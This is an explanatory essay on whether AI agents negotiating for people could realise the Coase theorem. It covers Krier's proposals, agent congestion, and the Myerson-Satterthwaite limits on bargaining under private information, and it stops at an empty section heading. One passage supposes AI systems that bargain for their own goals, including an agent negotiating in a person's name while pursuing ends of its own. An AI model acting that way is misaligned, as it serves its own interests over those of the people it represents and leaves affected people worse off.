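# Why bargaining among AI agents may fail to produce outcomes humans would endorse

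## Coase's argument and what it would mean for people to endorse a bargain

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks for a person or an organisation, such as searching, comparing offers, sending messages, spending money and negotiating. Some economists and technologists expect them to reduce the time, effort and expense of bargaining so much that neighbours, firms and towns could settle disputes over noise, pollution or building by private deal, instead of leaving them to courts and regulators. Critics reply that this would remove only one of several obstacles, and that people might reject many of the deals the agents would make. Both sides start from an argument that the British economist Ronald Coase published in 1960, which economists now call the Coase theorem.

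Coase wrote about externalities, which are costs or benefits that an action imposes on people who did not agree to it, such as smoke from a factory. Most economists of the time followed Arthur Pigou and recommended that the state tax the smoke, keep factories out of residential districts, or make the factory owner compensate the neighbours. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that stopping the smoke spares the neighbours but hurts the owner, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In one of his examples, a London lawsuit of 1879, a confectioner had run noisy mortars in his kitchen for decades before the doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The doctor found that he could not listen to his patients' chests, and won an order to stop the machinery. Both the mortars and the doctor's choice of where to build caused the disturbance.

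A tax that ignores this can waste money. In another of Coase's examples, a factory's smoke does 100 of damage a year, a device to prevent it would cost the owner 90, and the residents could avoid the damage for 40 by moving or taking precautions. If the owner is taxed 100 for the smoke, he installs the device, which costs 50 more than the cheapest remedy.

### The same outcome whoever holds the right

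Suppose a factory's night shift earns its owner 100 a week, and the noise costs the only neighbour 160 a week. She would pay up to 160 a week for quiet, and would accept no less than that to put up with the noise. Running the shift therefore causes a net loss of 60 a week.

If the law gives the neighbour a right to quiet, the owner can try to buy her consent. He would pay at most 100, since that is all the shift earns him, and she would accept no less than 160. Economists call the most a buyer would pay, or the least a seller would accept, a reservation price. Because the owner's reservation price is lower than the neighbour's, they make no deal and the shift stops.

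If the owner instead has the right to make noise, the shift runs unless he and the neighbour reach a deal. Without one, he keeps his 100 and she bears her 160. This is their disagreement point, meaning what each gets without a deal. But she would pay up to 160 for quiet and he would accept anything above 100, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off, and the shift stops again. The difference of 60 between these reservation prices is the gains from trade, which the payment divides between them. At a price of 130 each gains 30, while at 155 the owner gains 55 and the neighbour 5.

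| Who holds the right | Night shift | Owner's position | Neighbour's position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, no deal | runs | +100 | −160 | −60 |
| Owner, deal at 130 | stops | +130 | −130 | 0 |
| Neighbour | stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the noise ends under either rule, and the law decides only who pays, which still matters to both people. The payment is at least 100 and the whole gain from the deal is 60, so who gets the right matters more to the neighbour than whether the bargain succeeds. If the noise cost her only 60, then by the same logic the shift would run whoever held the right. The owner would pay her between 60 and 100 if she held it and nothing if he did.

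Coase used the example of a farmer and a neighboring cattle-raiser. The farmer makes a $2 profit from a piece of land, but the cattle do $3 of damage to the crop, which the cattle-raiser must pay for. If the cattle-raiser instead pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land unplanted, both gain. Coase then showed that the herd would be the same size if the cattle-raiser owed nothing for damage, because giving up money he could have received for keeping fewer animals is as much a cost to him as paying damages.

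Coase's argument contains two claims. The first is that the parties reach an efficient outcome, usually meaning Pareto efficient, where nobody can gain any further unless someone else loses. The second is that they reach the same outcome whoever starts with the right. The efficiency claim rests on the idea that both sides have a reason to make any available change that would benefit them both. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) formalizes part of this reasoning. If there are finitely many goods and people, and every swap strictly benefits both sides, no earlier distribution can recur, so trading has to end. The final distribution can still depend on the initial one, so many economists assert only the efficiency claim.

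### What the argument assumes

Coase explicitly assumed that the markets for what the parties produce are competitive, that the legal right is clear at the start, and that deals cost nothing to make. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) surveys decades of attempts to disprove the theorem, which have revealed several more assumptions. Six conditions matter for a dispute like the one over the night shift.

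The entitlement, meaning the right someone holds before bargaining begins, has to be clear, because nobody pays for something that may already be theirs. It also has to be closed to newcomers. If anyone may open a noisy workshop beside the neighbour, paying the first owner to stop encourages a second to open one and ask for the same money.

Coase's argument requires bargaining to be free of transaction costs, which he listed as the costs of discovering whom to deal with, telling them one's terms, haggling, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Suppose these costs come to 70 in the factory case. The deal would gain only 60, so nobody makes it. The noise then continues if the owner holds the right and ends if the neighbour does, so the law determines the outcome as well as the payment.

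Everyone affected has to take part in the bargain, so a second household down the street would have to join too. This condition is easy to miss because Coase's own illustrations mostly involve two parties. The parties also have to know how much the outcome is worth to each other. An owner who wrongly believes that the neighbour would pay 200 may insist on 180 and lose the deal. The agreement has to be enforceable, or the owner can take the neighbour's money and restart the shift a month later. Finally, there must be no wealth effects, meaning that whether someone holds the right must not affect their wealth enough to change what they would pay for quiet.

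Even these six are not enough, because two people who know that 60 is available may still fail to agree on how to share it. When Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer carefully listed the theorem's assumptions in 1982, they felt they had to state separately that the parties will strike mutually beneficial bargains when nothing stands in their way, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Economists also disagree about what counts as a transaction cost. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, include private information, meaning what one party knows and the other cannot check, while others treat it as a separate problem. Medema points out that the theorem is false under a narrow definition, because people with private information can bargain badly even when talking costs nothing, and nearly true by definition under a broad one. He adopts the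 broad definition, under which zero transaction costs means that everybody knows everything relevant about everybody else, and regards the resulting theorem as valid.

How we define "transaction costs" matters for AI. A machine that negotiates for pennies lowers every cost on Coase's list, but the owner may still not know how much the neighbour values quiet. It is clearer to use the term only for the costs Coase listed and to treat hidden values as a separate obstacle.

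Coase did not think that the world met these conditions. He called costless dealing "a very unrealistic assumption" in the same article, and by Medema's count the negotiation argument fills only 14 of its 44 pages. Much of the rest concerns the choice among imperfect arrangements: private deals, bringing both activities under one firm, government regulation, or leaving the nuisance alone. He thought regulation was especially likely to help where a nuisance affects many people, as smoke usually does. George Stigler turned the negotiation argument into a "theorem" in a 1966 textbook. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) called the theorem "infamous" and described it as a stepping stone towards the study of economies in which deals cost something. Medema likewise treats it as a benchmark whose assumptions no real policy problem satisfies. The theorem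 is useful for diagnosis, because when a bargain fails or turns out badly, one can ask which assumption did not hold.

### Agents that bargain for people, and AI systems that bargain for themselves

Interest in the theorem has revived because AI agents appear able to perform many of the tasks on Coase's list. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, defines agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. It suggests that agents might learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. In the factory case, the neighbour would tell her agent what a quiet night is worth to her, the owner would do the same with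 his, and the two agents would settle a price without further involvement from either principal. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes such an agent as a "fiduciary extension" of its principal.

Even enthusiasts don't think this guarantees good outcomes. Shahidi and colleagues warn that adopting agents can make sense for each user and still leave the market as a whole worse than it could be, particularly when deals affect third parties, agents follow their principals' wishes imperfectly, or one side knows more than the other.

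All of these proposals concern agents acting for people. AI systems might also bargain for themselves, a case that the definition of Shahidi and colleagues leaves out. Suppose the factory belongs to an AI system that has no principal and keeps the 100 a week to spend on its own goals. This might happen because the law grants such systems property and contract rights, or because they control resources in practice regardless of the law.

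The gains from a bargain are added up the same way whether AI agents act for people or for themselves, but different parties receive them. The gains go to people or their organisations when agents act for them, whereas AI systems acting for themselves keep a share. A total that includes the systems' share can therefore be large even when people receive very little. The two settings can also overlap in practice, since an agent may negotiate in the neighbour's name while pursuing ends of its own.

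### Three tests of a bargain

People endorse an outcome, in the sense used here, if they accept it after understanding how it came about and what it does. A bargain can fail to earn that acceptance in three ways, only one of which is inefficiency.

Bargaining may leave gains unused. If the agents cannot agree on a price and the night shift keeps running, the two principals together lose 60 a week that they could have shared. Economists call this outcome inefficient, and low transaction costs are supposed to prevent it. The test here is whether the bargain captures the gains available to the principals.

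A bargain can pass that test however it divides the gains. A deal in which the neighbour pays 159 is as efficient as one in which she pays 101, and both are as efficient as the outcome in which she holds the right and pays nothing. Coase wrote that the size of the payment would depend on the shrewdness of the bargainers and would only shift income between them. An economist studying production can ignore the division, but a woman who pays 159 a week to sleep probably won't, and she may object to the price or to having to pay at all. The second test is therefore whether the people in the bargain can accept both how it divides the gains and the rights it started from.

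Critics in the 1970s pressed this point. The economist William Baumol remarked that if harm always has two causes, a murder victim becomes an accessory to the crime. Medema answers that Coase's argument shows only that production is the same whichever side pays, not that victims should pay. This is correct, but if production is the same under both rules, the theorem cannot help anyone choose between them. Coase himself conceded that comparisons of market value are too narrow a basis for choosing social arrangements, and he cited Frank Knight's view that problems of welfare economics "must ultimately dissolve into a study of aesthetics and morals".

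The remaining test concerns outsiders, people whom a deal affects but who take no part in the bargaining and hold no right that the parties must buy. Suppose the owner has the right to make noise and can move the night shift across the river for 10 a week, which leaves it earning 90. The noise there would cost another household 70 a week, and no agent represents that household. The neighbour can now buy quiet for little more than 10, whereas stopping the shift would have cost her more than 100, so the two agents agree on the move. The outcome is efficient even counting all three parties, because the household would pay at most 70 to end the noise and the owner would want at least 90. But the household is 70 a week worse off through a deal it had no part in. If its loss were 160, the two agents would sign the same contract, although the three parties together would then be 70 a week worse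 off than if the shift had stopped.

This last test matters most of the three when AI systems bargain for themselves. Two such systems could achieve every gain available to them and split the gains evenly, yet leave every person affected in the same position as the household across the river.

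## The case for letting AI agents bargain over side effects

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published the fullest version of the case for agent bargaining in September 2025, writing in a personal capacity. He starts from a 1986 result by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that externalities are the norm when information is imperfect and markets are incomplete. Their result became a standard argument for regulation. Krier accepts that externalities are this common, but he doubts that a central authority is the right body to deal with them.

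Krier takes his main reason from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that planners cannot know what individuals know about their own circumstances. A council that sets a noise limit does not know which household has a newborn, or who would put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. The residents know these things but could do little with the knowledge, because finding each other, agreeing on terms and enforcing them takes more effort than most such disputes are worth. Krier argues that this is why societies fell back on uniform rules, which are blunt and which special interests learn to exploit. He also cites Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that govern fisheries and forests through intricate local rules.

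If regulation exists because bargaining was too expensive, then cheap bargaining removes much of the reason for it. Krier expects bargaining to become cheap once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks people typically do. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might then cost pennies. Each person would have an agent that learned their preferences over many conversations and could state them in fine detail to millions of other agents. Those preferences might include sharing a car to work only if this adds less than ten minutes, or paying a fraction of a cent more for clean electricity at off-peak hours.

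### A delivery truck and a factory

One of Krier's examples is a delivery truck whose route might pass the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent announces a price for driving down the street, and the truck's agent compares that price with the cost of going another way. A ban on emissions, by contrast, would apply equally to every street and journey.

Suppose a detour costs the delivery firm £3. On one street, the fumes would do the residents £1 of harm in total, so the firm pays them and the truck drives through. On a second street, a family with an asthmatic child would need another £4 in compensation, which brings the total to £5, so the truck takes the detour. A ban would force a £3 detour to prevent £1 of harm on the first street, and having no rule would cause £5 of harm on the second to save £3. Either mistake wastes £2, so bargaining is worthwhile only if it costs less than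 that. A driver couldn't negotiate with twenty households for £2, but agents might settle the matter in a second. They could also waive the fee for a neighbour in labour who needs the fastest way to the hospital, because the other residents want her to get there.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), Obadia's programme thesis, uses the same example. It points out that nobody would draft a contract over two pence of pollution, so cities either close a street to vehicles or let residents breathe the fumes.

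Cheap bargaining could also help people who each lose only a little. Suppose a factory wants to increase its emissions, at a cost of $200 a year to each of 10,000 residents. Few people would hire a lawyer over $200, so the factory may get its way even though the residents lose $2 million a year between them. Krier thinks this helps explain why a polluter is more likely to get away with building beside a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons. He imagines the residents' agents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a single price for their consent. If that price is $2 million a year, the factory can pay it and still gain when the extra emissions are worth $3 million a year to it, but will drop the plan when they are worth only $1.5 million.

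This example assumes that the factory needs the residents' consent. If the law already permits the emissions, the residents would have to pay the factory instead. The coalition would still be useful, but it would no longer bring money to a poor neighbourhood.

Krier applies the same idea to many smaller conflicts. Taxis could pay to cut through a London neighbourhood that now shuts out cars at certain hours. An insurer could offer a discount to customers who let their agents discourage them from buying sugary food. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access. Krier builds on the picture of an agent economy in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). *Virtual Agent Economies* adds that people could trade favours across unrelated matters. If two agents want the same holiday accommodation,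 one can give way, receive a payment in a currency made for agents, and spend it on a request that its user cares about more.

### Krier's safeguards

Krier expects some people to try to abuse such a system. In one example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood and must find a price that every homeowner will accept. Any one of them could hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer agrees, the owners are all paid at a common price, so an owner who exaggerates risks losing the deal without raising their own payment. The club works only if its rules make honest reporting the best strategy for every member.

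Some owners might still name a price meant to stop anything from being built. To deter them, Krier proposes a tax on self-declared prices, based on an idea from the economist Arnold Harberger. At a rate of 1 percent a year, someone who claimed a value of $10 million to block the project would owe $100,000 annually. Krier also wants any coalition that vetoes a project to compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as tenants who face higher rents, with agents calculating the amounts.

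These measures would discourage bluffing, but they also weaken the right that the bargaining is supposed to respect. A homeowner who has to pay for refusing no longer has a full right to refuse. A homeowner who really would need at least $10 million to accept the building also pays the same tax as one who is pretending.

Krier suggests that governments or philanthropists pay for a basic agent for people who cannot afford a good one, as governments already pay for public defenders. They could also hand out vouchers or computing credits. He would give generous credits for democratic decisions and healthcare choices, but would not subsidise disputes over garage parking. Alternatively, everyone could receive the same allowance and spend it as they liked, so the state would not have to decide which disputes matter.

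Krier imagines agents using prices for commercial matters such as delivery routes, but giving each person an equal vote on community values, regardless of wealth. He counts the character of a neighbourhood as such a value, yet his developer gets permission to change it by paying. The two methods can easily give opposite answers. Sixty of a hundred households might vote against a building even though the developer could afford to pay all hundred enough to accept it. Before agents can switch between the methods, somebody has to decide which one applies to each issue.

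Krier compares the controls on an agent to nested Russian dolls. The outermost is the law, under which no agent may help its user commit fraud or obtain a bioweapon. The company that supplies the agent sets its own terms within the law, and Krier expects competition to drive out agents that serve their users badly. Within both limits, the agent does what its user wants.

### What Krier concedes

Krier does not think bargaining can settle who should start with which rights. He calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", because it determines who ends up richer and can also change the outcome. A poor farmer who needs cash might sell the right to pollute for a low price, even if the pollution does more harm than good. People also tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, so rights may stay where the law first puts them even when bargaining is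 easy. Krier would start from the rights that centuries of court decisions have produced and leave changes to democratic politics. He considers today's political systems slow and captured by special interests, but thinks agents could improve them.

In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin later asked Krier how this would work for noise. He suggested keeping an 11 p.m. curfew but treating it as the time when the right passes from the host of a party to the neighbour. Before 11, a neighbour who wants quiet has to pay the host, and after 11 the host has to pay the neighbour. This works well where a rule already exists, but many nuisances have none. When Benzell brought up an office neighbour who does not wash, Krier's instinct was that the man harms nobody and so has a right to smell. Fradkin, who also co-wrote *The Coasean Singularity?*, answered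 that the man certainly does harm people. Krier had already called the question "highly political", and better agents would not change that.

The state would also have to enforce the bargains. If the delivery firm agrees to the clean-air fee and then refuses to pay, a court must be able to make it pay. Krier hopes that most cases would never reach court, because agents could keep track of each other's reputations and put money in escrow until both sides have done what they promised. He admits that it is harder to make the state itself keep its promises.

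Finally, bargaining does not work for some dangers. An agent cannot strike a deal with someone who intends to release a pathogen, and no payment could compensate everyone the attack might kill. Krier wants the state to prohibit actions that create such risks. His proposal therefore covers fumes, noise, parking and buildings, and leaves the worst risks from AI to government.

Krier's essay described noise limits and electricity prices that adjust continuously as bids come in, with governance moving "from statute to thermostat". He was more cautious in the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, where he called near-costless negotiation at scale "a big assumption". He could imagine agents arranging meetings well within a couple of years, but expected bargaining over noise to take longer, since city councils would have to adopt the technology and residents would have to accept it as legitimate.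 Benzell raised the video game *Helldivers 2*, in which citizens fill in a questionnaire and an algorithm works out the policies for them. Krier agreed that this would be undesirable, and said that being a good neighbour and taking part in civic life are worth protecting from the market.

### Why bargaining might get cheaper

Krier says more about what cheap bargaining would allow than about why it would become cheap. Shahidi and colleagues examine why, though they write more about shopping, hiring and housing than about pollution. They begin by pointing out that many transaction costs are the cost of people's time, and that software that can do the same work costs very little to copy.

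An agent looking for a flat can assess thousands of listings and ask for many quotes at once, while a person can view only a few. Some tasks that used to take too much effort therefore become worthwhile. Agents can also make up for inexperience. A family that buys a home once a decade negotiates with professionals who make such deals every day, but its agent could draw on the experience of millions of transactions. The agent can also monitor the deal afterwards for longer than any person would.

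Standard models of bargaining assume that people are impatient, because haggling takes time they could spend on something else. An AI agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start early and run many negotiations at once. In January 2026, for instance, it could already have been negotiating a rental for the summer of 2027. This should help people find better offers, but impatience also gives both sides a reason to settle. Two agents that lose nothing by waiting may each wait for the other to give in, while the harm they are bargaining over, such as noise that keeps a neighbour awake, continues.

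Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make it practical to use some procedures that economists have long admired in theory. Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, matches two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. The side that makes the offers does best by stating its true preferences. But every participant has to rank all the options, which is exhausting when there are thousands. An agent could produce the ranking from a paragraph describing what its user wants.

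How well an agent could judge its owner's preferences depends on how many are involved. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting, safety, style and dozens of other things. Small errors add up across so many preferences, so Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents sooner where preferences are simple. By that reasoning, an agent would be better at putting a price on one noisy night than at judging what its owner wants the neighbourhood to look like in twenty years.

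### Congestion, hidden prices and useful friction

Easier communication can also make a market worse. When AI can write a tailored job application with almost no effort from the applicant, people send many more of them, and employers spend longer sorting through them and may miss the best candidate. Each applicant acts sensibly, but the extra work falls on other people, so Shahidi and colleagues treat this congestion as an externality in its own right.

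Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas simulated the problem in Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*. Their simulated customers looked for contractors to do jobs ranging from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. AI agents improved the matches when the market was small, because they could work out what a customer wanted from a few lines of free text. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 percent to 2 percent, and the net benefit to everyone dropped by 88 percent. By those figures, contractors answered only about a fifth as many requests in total as before.

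Krishnan and Imas then gave the agents money and prices so they could show how much they wanted a match, and most of the lost benefit returned. This gives supporters of agent bargaining some support, since their remedy for pollution also worked for congestion. But the researchers had to add the remedy themselves, and agents in their earlier simulations had not formed markets on their own either. The size of the effect depends on how they built the simulation, so the 88 percent is not a forecast for any real market.

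Sellers may also respond to better-informed buyers by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to push sellers of the same product towards a single price, but Shahidi and colleagues note that this mostly did not happen. Agents could even widen price differences by matching people so closely to particular products that fewer sellers compete for each customer. A firm that learns more about its customers can also charge each of them closer to the most they would pay. Such a market might waste less but leave buyers no better off.

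Some businesses benefit directly from keeping transaction costs high. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild warns that large platforms can keep their customers by restricting which agents may communicate with each other. Bargaining costs would then stay high no matter how good the technology became.

Another objection is that some friction is useful. One reader of Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute pointed out that overcoming it can reveal what people really want or are able to do. In a dispute over noise, a neighbour who gives up an evening to speak at a council meeting shows that the noise matters to her. If agents can file a complaint for every resident without any effort from the residents, the council can no longer tell her apart from people who barely notice the noise.

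Shahidi and colleagues raise the same problem and expect platforms to reintroduce costs deliberately, for example by charging people to post. In Krier's scheme, too, money could replace effort as the sign of sincerity, but imperfectly. Giving up an evening is a sacrifice for rich and poor alike, whereas £50 means much less to the rich. Money also shows sincerity only when people are paying it. Offering £50 for quiet shows that a neighbour cares about it, but demanding £50 to put up with noise does not, which is why Krier needs his bargaining club and his tax.

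Some effort is also worthwhile for its own sake. When John Horton presented the chapter at a workshop in September 2025, the slides by Shahidi and colleagues cited Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes as a counterpoint, because people sometimes enjoy transaction costs. They may also enjoy talking to a neighbour about a party.

Making transactions easier may make other burdens more important. On her blog Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling describes a household whose agent buys electricity and charges the car overnight. The bill is lower in the morning, but the family does not know what the agent did or why. Someone still has to tell the agent what the family wants, check its work and take responsibility for mistakes. People also discover some of their preferences only when they see a result they dislike, so Kiesling thinks agents do not solve Hayek's knowledge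 problem but move it into the relationship between people and their agents.

### Claims that evidence can test

Agents will plausibly make searching, messaging and drafting cheaper, but Krier's examples require more. The truck's agent and the residents' agents have to reach a deal without knowing each other's reservation prices. The family's agent has to pursue what the family wants, the delivery firm has to pay, and the detour must not move the fumes to a street where nobody has an agent. The factory example also requires 10,000 people to settle on one price. Researchers can learn a good deal about each of these requirements from theory and experiments, but these methods cannot settle whether the residents ought to have a right to clean air in the first place.

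Researchers have begun to run such tests. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) starts from the idea of a Coasean singularity and introduces CT-Bench, a benchmark in which self-interested agents built on language models try to cooperate in a bargaining task. The agents negotiate their own contracts, some formal and some in ordinary language. ARIA is funding its programme with nearly £50 million. The programme includes an arena in Britain where agents will run organisations that trade, make payments and sell real products.

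Krier's argument concerns agents more capable than those in most experiments so far, so a failure in those experiments counts less against it if more capable agents would avoid that failure. A better model may help an agent that overlooks a good deal because it reasons badly. It may not help an agent that loses the deal because the other side has good reason to lie, since the other side will have a better model too.

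Rothschild complains that researchers often measure agents against an all-knowing ideal rather than against the people the agents would replace. A bargain that captured 60 percent of the available gains would fall well short of the efficient outcome in the Coase theorem, but it would be much better than a planning dispute that captured none.

Evidence can also partly settle whether people would want to live this way. Another reader at the Cosmos Institute objected that much of this pricing of good and bad side effects is already possible, and that people hate it. Krier expects attitudes to change through small successes, starting with agents that negotiate the office thermostat setting or divide household chores.

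## The objection from private information

Suppose the factory owner has the right to run his night shift, which earns him 100 a week. He does not know what quiet is worth to the neighbour, but considers every figure from 0 to 200 a week equally likely. His AI agent can make her agent one final offer to stop the shift for a weekly payment. If his agent asks for 101, she accepts about half the time, and he gains 1 when she does. If it asks for 150, she accepts only a quarter of the time, but he then gains 50. That price earns him the most on average, so his agent asks for it. If she values quiet at 140, she refuses and the shift keeps running, although stopping it would have created 40 a week for the two of them to share.

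The neighbour has the same reason to hold back. If her agent made the final offer and knew as little about the owner's earnings, it would offer 70, half of what quiet is worth to her, and he would refuse. Neither agent has reasoned badly, and the offers cost nothing to send.

More haggling may not help. If the neighbour refuses to pay 150, the owner learns that quiet is probably worth less than that to her, so he would like to lower his price. But if she expects him to lower it, she may refuse 150 even when she would otherwise have paid it.

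### What Myerson and Satterthwaite proved

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of organising the bargaining gets rid of this problem. In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer may want. In the factory case, the owner sells quiet to the neighbour. The seller's reservation price is his cost, and the buyer's is her value. Each person knows only their own figure and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range. The theorem requires that every part of each range has some chance of occurring, that the two draws are independent, and that the ranges overlap, so neither person can be sure beforehand whether a deal is worthwhile. It also assumes that both people are risk neutral and that an extra pound is worth the same to them however rich they are.

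One would like a bargaining procedure to have four properties:

- It is efficient, so the object changes hands whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and never when the cost is higher.
- It is incentive compatible, which means that each person does best by reporting their true figure if they expect the other to do the same.
- It is voluntary, in that nobody who knows their own figure expects to lose by taking part.
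- It needs no outside subsidy, so the seller receives only what the buyer pays.

Under the theorem's assumptions, no procedure has all four properties, though giving one up can make the other three possible. For example, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed a procedure that is efficient, rewards honesty and needs no outside money, but some people would expect to do worse by taking part than by staying out.

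Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies to ordinary haggling as well as to procedures in which both sides report their figures honestly, because of the revelation principle. Suppose two people haggle, each using their best strategy against the other, and a mediator then offers to take their figures in confidence and play those strategies for them. Neither gains by lying to the mediator, because anyone who did would also have gained by changing strategy in the original haggle. An honest procedure can therefore achieve whatever haggling achieves, so if no honest procedure is efficient, no haggling is either. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) extends the result to bargaining that drags on, provided both sides discount the future at the same rate. Part of the gain is then lost to delay, as when a union strikes for weeks before accepting terms that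 both sides could have signed at the start.

This problem can arise even when bargaining is quick and free. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the two sides already find each other, talk, write the contract and enforce it for free, so an agent that removed all these costs, as Krier hopes, would still ask for 150 in the factory case. Honesty between the agents would not be enough, since the owner could falsely tell his own agent that the shift earns 150. If each side could reliably prove its figure, the problem would change, because the figures would no longer be private.

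### Why the gains cannot pay for honesty

The proof is easiest to follow when the seller's cost and the buyer's value both lie between 0 and 1, with every number in that range equally likely. If a procedure is efficient, a buyer with a value of 0.6 gets the object whenever the seller's cost is below 0.6, which happens 60 percent of the time. A buyer with a value of 0.61 could claim a value of 0.6. She would then get the object as often and pay as much as the buyer at 0.6, but because the object is worth 0.01 more to her, she would be 0.006 better off on average. An honest report must therefore leave her at least 0.006 better off than the buyer at 0.6, or she would gain by lying.

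The same argument applies to every small step up from 0. Together, the steps imply that a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2, since taking part is voluntary and even a buyer with a value of 0 cannot expect a loss. Over all values from 0 to 1, this averages 1/6. A seller with cost *c* sells with probability 1 − *c*, so by the same reasoning he must expect to gain at least (1 − *c*)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The buyer and seller together must therefore gain at least 1/3 on average. But the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost only half the time, and by an average of 1/3 when it does, so trade creates an average gain of only 1/6 and somebody else has to supply the other 1/6.

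Myerson and Satterthwaite also derive the missing sum for other distributions. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that the seller's cost is below *t*, and 1 − *G*(*t*) the chance that the buyer's value is above *t*. The smallest subsidy needed is the integral of *F*(*t*)(1 − *G*(*t*)) over the interval where the possible costs and values overlap. Both factors are positive there, so the subsidy is positive too.

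Ausubel and colleagues describe a scheme in which, if the two trade, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Each person's report affects whether they trade but not the price they face, so each does best by reporting honestly. With a cost of 0.5 and a value of 0.8, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.8, and each gains 0.3. But the trade creates a total gain of only 0.3, so the organiser loses 0.3. An entry fee would not recover the money. A buyer with a value of 0 expects no gain and would refuse to pay a fee, and the organiser cannot charge the other buyers either, because any of them could claim to have a value of 0.

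### How many worthwhile deals disappear

For values between 0 and 1, the best procedure without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. Deals then happen in 9/32 of cases instead of 1/2. But the missing deals are the least valuable, so the average gain falls only from 1/6 to 9/64, or 84 percent of what is possible.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied a simple game that achieves this. Both sides name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, with values on a scale of 0 to 1, the seller asks for two-thirds of his cost plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of her value plus 1/12. On the factory's scale of 0 to 200, an owner whose shift earns 100 asks for about 117, a neighbour who values quiet at 160 offers about 123, and they settle on 120. A neighbour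 who values quiet at 140 offers only 110, so they don't trade.

This result also depends on bargainers having unusual self-discipline. Ausubel and colleagues point out that in 7/32 of cases, both sides can tell from the two offers that a deal would benefit them, but the rules require them to walk away. Bargainers who expect to reopen talks in such cases would make different offers from the start, and may end up with less than 84 percent.

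| Procedure | When trade happens | Share of cases | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with an average subsidy of 1/6 | value exceeds cost | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best without a subsidy | value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | value is above 1/2 and cost below it | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

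With a posted price, someone announces a price of 1/2 and each side accepts or rejects it. This captures less of the possible gains from trade but is very hard to manipulate. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), a survey, recounts a proof by Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson that only posted prices meet all three of these strict conditions: honesty is best whatever the other side does, nobody ever regrets taking part, and the procedure needs no outside subsidy. How much of the gains posted prices capture depends on who is bargaining. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that they lose at most half of the possible gains when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. The guarantee weakens when worthwhile trades are rare.

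The broker in the last row is a company that controls the only channel the two sides can trade through. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that it earns most by blocking every trade in which the gap is below 1/2. This eliminates half of the possible gain, and the broker keeps half of the rest. A platform that hosted all the negotiations between people's agents would have the same incentive to block trades, even if messages on it were free.

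The 84 percent figure holds for one convenient distribution. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure without a subsidy captures at least half of the possible gain for any distributions, and in some cases barely more. Earlier work had placed the worst case between 32 and 74 percent. But designing the best procedure requires knowing exactly how likely each cost and value is, and Liu and colleagues describe such procedures as often "notoriously complex and brittle". A system settling millions of small disputes would more plausibly use something like posted prices.

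The theorem therefore rules out the full efficiency in Coase's argument, but it does not show that agent bargaining is a poor way to settle disputes. Private information handicaps people as much as it handicaps their agents. Rothschild compares agents with the people they would replace, and by that standard a procedure that captures 75 percent could still be a large improvement.

### Conditions under which the result lapses

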